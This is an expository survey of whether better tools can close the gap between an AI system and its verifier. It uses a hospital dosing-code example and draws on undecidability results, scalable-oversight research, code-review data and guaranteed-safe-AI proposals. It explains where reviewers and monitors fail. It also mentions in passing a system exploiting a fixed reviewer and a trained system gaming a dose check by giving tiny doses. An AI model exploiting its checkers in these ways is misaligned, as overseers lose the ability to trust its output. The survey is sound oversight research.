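# Structural and Contingent Limits on AI Oversight: Can Better Tools Close the Gap Between a System and Its Verifier?

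## What makes a limit on oversight structural or contingent

Oversight of an AI system means deciding whether to accept its output. This becomes difficult when the system is more capable than its checker, which may be a person, a weaker AI model or an ordinary program. The checker may have less skill, less time or less information than the system. Better tools would remove some of these difficulties, but others result from the relationship between the system and its checker and can be removed only by changing that relationship.

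Suppose a hospital uses software to compute drug doses. An AI system submits a 10,000-line change to that software, and a reviewer has two hours to accept or reject it. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed data on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that an effective pace for an individual reviewer was 200 lines an hour or less. At 200 lines an hour, the reviewer would need 50 hours to read the whole change and could read only 400 lines, or 4 per cent of it, in two hours. Even a careful review could miss many defects, since careful reading found only somewhat more than half of those in the code studied. The developers in the study were reviewing their own programs, so the data are a rough guide to reviewing code written by a machine.

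A small flaw can do harm. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, published a recall of the Omnipod 5 Android app, which sends insulin commands to a wearable pump. The error occurs when a user enters a dose below one unit without a leading zero, such as .5 instead of 0.5. A reviewer could read every line of such an app's code and never think to try that input.

The hospital's reviewer is a verifier, meaning the person, model or program that, together with its tools, must decide whether to accept what the system produces. The hospital needs to know that the change never yields a dangerous dose, but in two hours the reviewer can establish only that 400 lines look sound and that the tests pass. The gap is the difference between what the hospital needs to know and what the reviewer can establish.

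Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to let a weaker verifier reliably supervise a more capable system. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills relevant to a task. It proposes studying this problem on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. Specialists can then judge whether a non-specialist working with an AI system has reached the right answer.

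### A form for stating a limit

The statement that nobody can verify an AI system is too loose to judge. It becomes definite in this form:

> No verifier of kind V can establish claim C about systems of class S, at cost K, with error at most e.

In the hospital example, V might be experienced programmers with the usual testing tools. C might be that no valid patient record makes the new code recommend more than the maximum safe dose. S would be all changes of up to 10,000 lines that the AI system could submit. K would be two hours of one reviewer's time, and e would be one wrong verdict in a thousand.

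More exactly, for every verifier v in V that uses no more than K, there is some s in S on which v gives the wrong verdict about C with probability greater than e. The verdict is wrong if v accepts a change that breaks C or rejects one that satisfies it. Both errors have to count, because a reviewer who rejects everything never lets a dangerous change through but is useless.

The words "at least one member" mean that the limit concerns the worst case. It would still hold if a reviewer judged nearly every change correctly but failed on a few. For a stream of routine changes, the average may matter more to the hospital. The worst case matters when something pushes the system towards changes that the reviewer misjudges, as training can. Geoffrey Irving, a cofounder of the alignment research organisation Resolution, gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.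 A Go program that trains to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, and then loses badly to a strong player. If developers train a coding system against a fixed reviewer in the same way, the error rate that the hospital measured on last year's changes may be far too low for this year's.

The five terms also let us compare limits. A limit is stronger if it covers more verifiers in V, holds for a larger K and a larger e, and applies even to a narrow class S. A theorem about all possible programs at an error of exactly zero may not apply to the hospital's problem, because the hospital could tolerate a small error and require all dosing code to follow a simple, restricted style.

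### Which term stays fixed

A limit on oversight is structural if it follows from a stated relation between the verifier and the system, so that no tool can remove it without changing that relation. The relation may concern their relative size, the verifier's position, its access to the facts, or its resources compared with the system's. A limit is contingent if some possible tool would remove it without changing the relation. A budget limit applies at the available budget, but more time or money per decision would remove it.

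The same obstacle can fall under any of these headings. Suppose the new code contains a rounding step that multiplies certain small doses by ten with one type of infusion pump, and the reviewer misses it.

If the reviewer had 50 hours instead of two, the chance of catching the step would rise to a little over one half, assuming the average that Kemerer and Paulk found applies to it. Up to that point, the obstacle is the time budget. But the hospital wants an error of one in a thousand, and 50 hours of reading will not achieve that. A program that runs the dosing function on every permitted combination of weight, drug and pump might achieve it, and could do so within the original two hours if there are few enough combinations. The obstacle is therefore contingent when K and e are fixed and the tools can vary.

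Now suppose that the reviewer sees only the submitted lines, and that the pump runs one of two versions of its own software, only one of which handles the rounded value correctly. The reviewer sees the same thing in both cases, so whatever tool the reviewer uses, the probability p of accepting the change is also the same. The reviewer is wrong with probability p if the pump has the bad version and 1 − p if it has the good one. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, however much time the reviewer has and however good the tool is. The limit is therefore structural relative to the reviewer's access. It need not be permanent, because the hospital can change that access by handing over the pump's software.

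The example also shows what evidence each classification needs. One working tool proves that a limit is contingent, but proving that a limit is structural requires an argument that also covers tools nobody has invented, like the argument from the sum of p and 1 − p. A long record of failed tools is compatible with either classification, and many obstacles in the field remain unsettled in this way.

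### Actions too subtle for the budget

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that humans are unable to understand. He considers it more central that a system may take very many actions, any one of which people would eventually understand, but only after an investigation too long to repeat for each. On this view, scalable oversight aims to reduce the human time needed to reach a verdict of a given quality, or to improve the quality of the verdict people can reach in a given time.

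Shlegeris's argument depends on the budget per action. A project that oversees many actions must divide its staff and money among them, so each gets a tiny share. He thinks that a lot of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models (the first with very large effects on the world) that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape scrutiny if the project spent its entire budget on that action, but very plausible that it would escape at the practical budget per action. He grants that the distinction between unaffordable and impossible oversight disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, since some would cost more to assess than the whole project has.

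Participants in the discussion under the post consider an AI agent that writes code, tests it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and submits the result. A reviewer must judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, for instance by adding a security hole. This is a fairly modest task, since the reviewer needs some understanding of the existing code, the agent's tests and the change's purpose, but does not need to know the best possible change.

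Shlegeris also separates throughput from latency. An oversight process has low throughput if the budget buys too few verdicts of the required quality. It has high latency if the verdicts come too late, so that agents sit idle while they wait for approval of a risky action, or a training process that learns from verdicts as it goes works less well. Spending more money can fix one problem and leave the other. The hospital could hire 25 reviewers, give each of them 400 lines, and have the whole change read at the recommended pace in two hours. That would solve the latency problem, but the change would still take 50 hours of skilled work, and ten such changes a week would take 500. Splitting the change also adds a weakness, because no reviewer reads all of it, and all 25 may miss a fault that depends on one line in the first portion and another in the last.

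The size of K is partly an open empirical question. If bigger models learn more from each verdict during training, developers might do best to use far fewer verdicts than they do today and put far more resources into each. Shlegeris thinks people neglect this possibility. He also asks for experiments on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example in audits of code for backdoors, which are deliberately hidden ways into a system.

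Ordinary software development seems to push K down. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The mean number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 in the first months of 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. If total review time stays the same, each change gets less than half the attention it had before.

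Reviewers report much the same. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, at least half the time, 47 per cent encountered changes too large to review and 35 per cent reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Sixty per cent encountered oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13 per cent encountered them less often. Nearly half said that code authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, which deprives reviewers of an easy source of help.

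Although 82 per cent of respondents had used AI for review, none of the survey's four measures of AI use and exposure was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to use the tools, rather than that the tools cause the difficulty. Most respondents thought AI had improved their reviews (78 per cent) and sped them up (68 per cent). The tools may have reduced the effort needed to reach a good verdict while the volume of code grew even faster, but self-reports from a single company are not enough to establish this.

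Some code changes get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that bore no trace of AI authorship. The share was lower for changes with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

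All of this fits Shlegeris's view that affordable attention is scarce, but the evidence comes from systems whose work people can still mostly follow. Irving expects a break once systems pass human level, and he does not trust evidence from present systems to carry over. If he is right, there will be more actions that no budget is large enough to oversee.

### Where researchers lean

Some researchers hold that advanced AI is unverifiable in principle. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that fully accurate verification is impossible even in theory, mainly on the grounds that every verifier would need a verifier of its own. He also grants that probabilistic methods should give as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. So the limit he asserts is structural when the allowed error rate, e, is zero, and looks much more like a budget limit when e is any larger.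 David Jilk, whom he quotes, similarly holds that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent absolutely conforms to a fixed set of rules.

Others look for conditions under which a weak verifier succeeds. Irving says that none of the methods now in use definitely works at scale, and he wants proofs and small experiments that separate the methods that work from those that fail. The most direct attempt to find such conditions is *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), co-written by the cryptographer Yael Kalai. It starts from a case close to the hospital's, in which a model has written a long legal contract that a person would have to check passage by passage. The paper constructs protocols in which one untrusted AI system convinces a verifier who consults human judgment only a few times. These protocols need special conditions, for instance that a small share of wrong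 human answers would not change the result, and the paper cites a proof that no such protocol exists for all computations.

These positions are mathematically compatible because Yampolskiy allows no error and considers AI in general, while Chen and colleagues narrow S and accept a small e. It is still disputed which setting is closer to the systems that people will have to oversee.

Anyone judging a claimed limit can start with C, because an impossibility theorem about programs in general may not apply to the property that the hospital needs. The next step is to consider the position of the verifier, who may see only part of what matters or be part of the system under examination. A weak verifier can also make the system help check itself, and then it matters how much computation an honest argument requires when the systems that produce it have limited computing power. Human judges err, so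 a method has to tolerate their mistakes. Access to a model's internals may let a verifier establish more. Measurements come last. They show how far existing tools narrow the gap, but the earlier steps are needed to tell whether better tools could close the rest.

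## Stating the claim: what undecidability does and does not rule out

The best-known impossibility result about checking programs is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program outputs for each input. One example is never outputting a dose above the maximum. Having at most 10,000 lines is instead a property of the code's text, and can be checked by counting the lines. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

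Let φₓ be the function that program number x computes. This function may have no value for some inputs, because a program can run forever. Let P be a set that contains some but not all of these functions. Then no algorithm decides, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

### The proof, with a dosing program

The proof starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, a program could apply it to its own code, then loop forever if the algorithm predicted that it would stop and stop if the algorithm predicted that it would loop, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

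Now suppose that a company sells a perfect safety checker, which takes any dosing program and always decides correctly whether it can output a dose above the maximum. Take any program M and any input w, and write a dosing program D that treats every patient record in the same way:

1. D runs M on w.
2. If M stops, D outputs ten times the maximum dose.

If M stops on w, D overdoses every patient. If M runs forever, D never reaches the second step, so it never outputs a dose. D is therefore safe exactly when M runs forever on w. Since anyone can write D mechanically from M and w, a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works with any other forbidden act in the second step.

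Rice's theorem is very strong in two respects, because it covers every algorithm (V) and any finite amount of time (K). It is weak in two others, because it only rules out checking all programs (S) with zero error (e). It implies that every checker fails on some program, but not that there is a single program on which every checker fails.

For a single program, a correct checker always exists. If the program is safe, a checker that always answers "safe" is correct, and if it is unsafe, a checker that always answers "unsafe" is correct. Nobody should trust either checker, but the example shows that undecidability applies only to infinite collections of programs. The hospital lacks a good reason to believe one answer or the other, and for many programs a proof can supply that reason.

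A particular proof system may be unable to prove that a particular safe program is safe. Let F be a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let G be a dosing program that searches the proofs in F for a contradiction and outputs an overdose only if it finds one. G is safe because F contains no contradiction. But Kurt Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, so F cannot prove that G is safe. A stronger system could, but the hospital does not need one because it can reject dosing software that searches for contradictions in arithmetic.

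The main way around Rice's theorem is to let a checker reject some safe programs. The checker can then be sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe one. An occasional wrong rejection does little harm when the AI system can rewrite its change in a simpler style and resubmit it.

### Yampolskiy's regress

Yampolskiy's main argument that AI is unverifiable is a regress in which every verifier needs a verifier of its own. The chain typically ends with a single human, whose workings nobody can verify. An AI system can itself serve as a verifier, and since no verifier is beyond doubt, no AI system is either. Writers on AI often cite Rice's theorem for the claim that AI is unverifiable, but Yampolskiy lists it only as a further obstacle, along with hardware failures and proofs too long for a person to read, one of which takes up 200 terabytes. He uses unverifiability again in *On Controllability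 of AI* (2020), as one of his grounds for doubting that people can control advanced AI.

The regress shows that certainty is unattainable, but it gives no reason to think the remaining doubt is large. The chain can end in a very small program. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check formal proofs. People would then have to understand only those lines, not the system or the proof. Independent checks reduce the doubt further. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a million. Real checkers may share a compiler or a chip, so their mistakes may not be fully independent, but this is an engineering problem.

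The regress also applies to all of mathematics and software, so it cannot show that AI is a special case. Yampolskiy separately suggests that more capable systems are harder to verify or control. He compares capability and control to position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where more precision about one means less about the other, but he does not derive the trade-off between capability and control.

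### Gumbau's theorems

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita tries to prove that no algorithm can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. An infallible verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time. He counts a system as general if it can run any algorithm, given enough memory, and can change its own code without restriction.

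He divides the problem into two cases. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, Rice's theorem and Gödel's result apply. If everything is finite, as in any real computer, he turns to a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem concerns sentences of first-order logic, such as "for every x there is a y that follows it". A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and a sentence can be true in some structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure, as long as the language has at least one relation between two objects.

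The proof again uses halting. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M: a grid of times and memory positions, the starting state, the rule for each step and a final state in which M stops. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If an algorithm could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, it would eventually list this negation whenever M runs forever. We could then decide whether M halts by running M and watching the list at the same time.

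Gumbau reads the sentence as a safety requirement and the structures as hardware configurations, so no algorithm can certify safety across all finite configurations. He also states that for any one fixed finite structure, exhaustive search can determine whether the requirement holds. His results therefore allow someone to verify the hospital's software on the hospital's pump.

The universal case is difficult because size has no upper limit. If the hospital wanted a guarantee for every pump with at most a given amount of memory, there would be finitely many configurations, and a search would in principle end. Gumbau argues correctly that configurations "up to size n, for all n" amount to all finite configurations, but a hospital can choose one n and check configurations only up to that size.

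The search may still take far too long. Gumbau shows that checking even a fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. He compares it to chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, a finite number but far too many to search. He also says that no procedure faster than exponential exists unless two standard complexity classes, P and PSPACE, are equal. This is too strong, because if the classes differ, the result rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. He acknowledges that the result concerns the worst case and does not make every requirement hard to check.

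### Systems that change themselves

A system that rewrites its own code may pass a safety check and later become unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification by a rule Φ, which turns program x into program Φ(x), and asks whether a program keeps its safety status, meaning that x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. No algorithm can decide this for every program under certain conditions, one of which is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same safety status under Φ is itself a non-trivial semantic property.

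From this he concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if we know that the present one is. His own example shows that this does not follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ replaces it with a program that answers at most one input. No successor is safe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict the result of the change with certainty. The only undecidable question was whether the present version is safe.

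The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose safety means never overdosing, and each new version runs the old one on a certain patient record and outputs an overdose as soon as it gets an answer. Even if we know that the old version never overdoses, we can predict whether the new version is safe only by deciding whether the old one ever answers on that record, which is again the halting problem.

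The hospital can avoid having to make such predictions by keeping the old version in use until a checker has approved the new one. Gumbau discusses this arrangement and objects that it takes time, and that a series of separate certificates never adds up to a guarantee that safety will persist. The delay is a real cost, and so is the loss of safe updates that the checker cannot approve. But if the pump runs only approved versions, and the checker never approves an unsafe one, then every version that runs is safe, however many there are. The updates must not be able to change the checker. (If a system has to approve its own successors, Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, creates a further difficulty.)

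### Must a supervisor be as general as the system?

Another option is to have a second AI system check the first. Gumbau Mezquita describes a tower in which each system supervises the one below it, and argues that every supervisor has the same problem as the system at the bottom. A finite tower has an unsupervised system at the top, and an infinite one has no level at which certification becomes possible. He takes this to be a general objection to scalable oversight, because a supervisor weaker than the system it checks has blind spots, and one strong enough to have none is itself a general AI system that nobody can certify.

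The argument about weak supervisors assumes that they judge a system only by its outputs on a limited set of inputs. Gumbau constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others, and the supervisor accepts it. This is a sound objection to relying on tests, since a reviewer who tries the dosing code on 400 patient records has no guarantee about the 401st. But Gumbau extends the argument to every verifier that finishes in finite time, because none can inspect infinitely many outputs. A verifier that reads the code does not need to inspect them. Anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "output zero" knows that it never prescribes an overdose.

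The other half of the argument depends on the premise that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system. Gumbau reasons that the supervisor has to represent everything the system can do, so it must be able to run any algorithm, and is therefore a general AI system itself. However, ordinary programming languages can express any algorithm, and nobody regards them as general intelligence. A verifier also does not have to represent everything a system can do to check a proof about it, just as a student can check a proof about all whole numbers without going through them one by one. Interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover, are further evidence that a verifier can be weaker than the system it checks.

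Gumbau's theorem about the tower also assumes that each supervisor modifies itself, but his argument for this premise gives no reason why a supervisor must do so. The theorem does not cover a proof checker of a few hundred lines that nobody ever changes. Such a checker cannot judge every program, but it can judge one that comes with a proof. Gumbau discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and objects that the system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Giving up those actions would make the system less capable, by an amount that depends on the task.

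He also accepts that no universal theorem can settle whether a particular system will become unsafe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) likewise uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. The same caution applies, because a system can be unpredictable in many ways and still never exceed a dose limit.

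### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but stress that it concerns arbitrary AI systems, and that developers do not have to use arbitrary ones. Developers can start from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems, all of which have the property.

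Melo and colleagues give the example of an ordinary neural network without loops. Each layer performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so a network with finitely many layers always halts. If its input is L bits long, one can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. Loops can remove the guarantee of halting. An AI agent may call the same network repeatedly until an output meets a stopping condition, which may never happen. They therefore propose a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

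A guarantee of halting is not enough to make other properties decidable if inputs can be arbitrarily long, though they sometimes write as if it were. For example, a new dosing program could take patient record number n, run M on w for n steps, and output an overdose if M has halted by then and a dose of zero otherwise. This program halts on every record, but it is safe exactly when M never halts on w, so its safety is as hard to decide as before. A complete check also needs a limit on input length, which their neural network has.

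They acknowledge that decidability does not make a system aligned, meaning that the system does what its developers intend, and that it may not make the check feasible. They suggest designing systems so that a check has to cover something like 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 cases would still take one machine about 38 million years at a billion cases a second.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that halting and finiteness make only individual configurations decidable. A system that modifies itself could turn into any of them, so the guarantee would have to cover them all, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finiteness alone solves the problem. It does not apply to a system that can change only through operations that preserve safety, because such a system cannot turn into every configuration. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his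 theorem on self-modification may not apply if developers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, although the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much capability a system loses under such restrictions, and neither paper measures this loss.

### One line that limits the dose

Checking the hospital's dosing code is a decidable problem, but exhaustive testing will not solve it in two hours. Suppose the code takes a single 64-bit number as input. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, or about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Each additional bit would double the time, and a real patient record is much longer than 64 bits.

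The hospital could instead require every dose to pass through one final line of code:

> If the computed dose is between zero and the maximum, send it to the pump; otherwise send nothing and sound an alarm.

The proof that the pump never receives a dose above the maximum has two cases. If the computed dose is within the permitted range, the pump receives it. Otherwise, the pump receives nothing. The reviewer does not need to understand any of the other 9,999 lines. Melo and colleagues describe the general form of this method, in which a judge function checks each output and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one the judge accepts.

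This is verification by construction. The hospital has required code in a form that makes the proof easy, so the reviewer no longer has to look for a proof about whatever code arrives. The obstacle to proving this particular claim was therefore contingent, since one line removes it within the original two hours.

The proof still assumes that every command to the pump goes through the final line, and that the rest of the code cannot alter that line or the stored maximum. It also depends on the line's exact wording. The shorter, seemingly equivalent instruction "if the dose is above the maximum, replace it with the maximum" would let through "not a number", a special value computers use for the results of meaningless calculations, because that value is neither above nor below any limit. The pump's motor can also fail while the software works perfectly. *On Controllability of AI* quotes an older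 objection of this kind, that although algorithms are logical structures and suit deductive proof, no proof can fully guarantee how a program will perform.

More importantly, a dose below the maximum may still be wrong for the patient. If the faulty rounding step turns 0.2 milligrams into 2 and the maximum is 5, the final line lets the dose through. A program that gives every patient a dose of zero also meets the requirement. The hospital could add a stricter one, such as that every dose lie within 5 per cent of what the treatment protocol prescribes. This would catch the rounding error but not show that the protocol is right for a patient with failing kidneys, or that the weight in the record is correct.

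The hospital proves that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, but its goal is for patients to get better and not come to harm. Better proof tools can make the proof easier, but they do not by themselves bring the specification closer to that goal.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to deal with this gap explicitly, using a group of methods they call "guaranteed safe AI". These methods have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The verifier's result can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model is needed because many requirements concern outcomes. For example, checking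 that "the dose does not harm the patient" requires a description of the patient's body, while "the dose is at most 5 milligrams" can be checked from the output alone.

The paper ranks versions of each part by how much safety they would give. World models range from none, through models that experts have fully audited, to models that follow provably from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal statement of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read. The paper counts only the top three of its eleven levels of verification as giving strong guarantees, and it acknowledges that reaching them takes a great deal of specialised work even for simple properties of software.

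Their examples differ in what a proof would require. One is translating a program from one programming language to another. The specification is that both versions do the same thing and the new one lacks certain security flaws. Proving this is difficult in general, but it is clear what a proof would have to show. Another example is an AI system for medical diagnosis. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, and its world model is a model of the human body in health and disease. Proving that the dose stays within the hospital's limit resembles the first example, but proving that it suits the patient would require a specification and world model like those in the second.

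A vague specification is a particular problem when a capable system works towards it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When people write the code, keeping doses below the maximum may go along with good treatment. But a system rewarded in training only for passing the check might learn to give everyone very small doses, if that is the easiest way to pass. The more thoroughly a system searches for ways to pass, the more accurate the specification has to be.

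The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* accepts formal methods as one tool among several but disputes the larger claims made for them. The speaker, who maintains the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, argues that a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for present verification tools. He also argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making DNA should first have to prove that the DNA is safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

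The objection about size applies to proofs about a neural network itself, but it has less force against proofs about what the network produces. The hospital can verify the dosing code without analysing the AI system that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly say that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI system, which may remain impossible to interpret.

Researchers can also sometimes replace a network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm and wrote it as a Python program, and the researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that explicit software can match machine learning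 at the tasks machine learning does best. If that doubt is right, some systems can't be replaced this way.

The objection about world models is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also let the model include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can become weak over many steps. With an error probability of one in a thousand at each step, the guaranteed probability after 1,000 steps is only about 37 per cent. Even with a flawless proof, only a more accurate model can raise that figure, and for a patient's body this requires more medical knowledge.

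### Machine-checked proofs in 2026

Proofs were quickly becoming easier to produce in 2026. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge that tests whether AI systems can produce correct proofs that people can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review, so verification still relied on specialists reading the arguments.

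By the start of August OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results that solved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography among the fields. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a relatively small program checks every step of a proof. In October OpenAI released another collection of mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs.

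If Lean accepts a model's proof, a human reviewer does not need to understand the argument. The model may be far better at mathematics than the reviewer, and may have written a proof that nobody can follow. But the reviewer still has to read the formal statement of the theorem and its definitions to check that they are right, because if the statement was mistranslated, the model has proved something else.

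OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, takes to mean per problem. He adds that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Those failures do not weaken the proofs that Lean accepted, but they matter to anyone who wants to rely on such proofs regularly. A hospital that accepts only code with a proof, for example, needs to know how often the AI system will supply one.

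The hospital could ask for a proof that the new code gives the same dose as the old code except in certain listed cases. The reviewer would then spend the two hours reading the list and the formal statement instead of 400 of the 10,000 lines. Producing such a proof is a larger task than formalising a theorem about pure mathematics, because someone would first have to describe the old code, its libraries and the pump's own software in a formal language. If that description left out the pump version that mishandles rounded values, the proof would succeed but the dose would still be wrong.

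## Locating the verifier: what a part can establish about the whole

Another argument for limits on oversight is that a verifier that is part of something larger can never fully know it, because a part cannot contain the whole. Unlike Rice's theorem, this argument does not require an infinite collection of programs, so it seems to apply even to a small pump with a fixed amount of memory.

The argument treats three different situations as one. In the first, the verifier is part of the system it checks, like a self-test routine that runs every night inside the dosing software. In the second, the verifier and the system are separate parts of one world and affect each other. For example, the AI system may have learned from a reviewer's past verdicts which changes get approved, while the reviewer tries to predict what it will do. In the third, the system is a component of a larger organisation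 that checks it from outside, as when the hospital runs the new software on a spare pump. A theorem about one of these situations may not hold in the others.

### How many states a verifier can tell apart

The simplest version of the argument is to count states. A verifier with 40 bits of memory has 2⁴⁰ possible states, while a system with 60 bits has 2⁶⁰. So each verifier state must correspond, on average, to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) system states that the verifier cannot tell apart. If the 40 bits include all the verifier's notes and instruments, better tools cannot change this without adding memory, so the limit is structural for a verifier of that size.

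A verifier can safely treat different system states as the same if the property it is checking has the same value in all of them. Suppose that 10 of the system's 60 bits hold the dose and the other 50 hold display settings. A verifier that reads only the dose cannot distinguish the 2⁵⁰ states that share a given dose, but the dose is above the maximum in either all of them or none. A yes-or-no property divides the system's states into two groups, so counting states shows only that the verifier needs at least two states to report its verdict.

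The verifier may need more memory while it works, but often not much. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether two 60-bit devices are in the same state. As long as the devices do not change in the meantime, the verifier can compare them bit by bit using eight bits of memory: six to keep its place, one to hold the bit it has just read, and one to record whether it has found a difference.

A verifier's limited memory becomes a real obstacle when it does not know the question in advance. Suppose it has 40 bits of memory and sees the 60-bit state once, and someone later asks for the value of any one bit. There are more possible states than possible memory records, so at least two states must leave the same record. Those states differ in at least one bit, and if asked about that bit, the verifier will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. It needs to store all 60 bits to be right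 every time. If it can tolerate errors, it could store the first 40 bits and guess the rest. With random bits and a random question, it would then be right five times in six.

### Matching the system's variety

A related argument about control draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he discusses in *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968). Variety here means the number of different states something can be in. People often take the law to mean that a supervisor needs as many possible responses as the system has possible behaviours.

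The exact law assumes that a regulator sees a disturbance and chooses a response, that the two together determine the outcome, and that for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. If only k outcomes ever occur, the regulator can use each response for at most k disturbances, because each of those disturbances must lead to a different outcome. The R responses therefore cover at most kR disturbances, so kR must be at least D.

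Suppose faults in a pump add 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 millilitres an hour to the flow, and a controller can subtract 0, 2 or 4. Six disturbances and three responses must produce at least two outcomes. At best, the controller leaves an error of 0 or 1 millilitre an hour. It would need six settings to remove the error every time.

The law's assumption does not hold for a reviewer who can reject changes. After a rejection the old software keeps running, whatever the AI system submitted, so the reviewer does not need a separate response to each dangerous change. Two responses, accept and reject, are enough to keep out any number of them, though the reviewer still has to decide which changes to reject.

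Refusal works only if the default is safe. If the AI system controlled an insulin pump from minute to minute, a verifier that refused all its commands could leave the patient without insulin. The verifier would have to choose suitable doses itself, and Ashby's law would apply to that task, with the patient's changing condition as the disturbance.

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) argues that Ashby's concept is a limited tautology rather than a generally applicable law, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss options for effective controllers. The safe default is a good example, since a designer trying to match the system's variety could easily overlook it.

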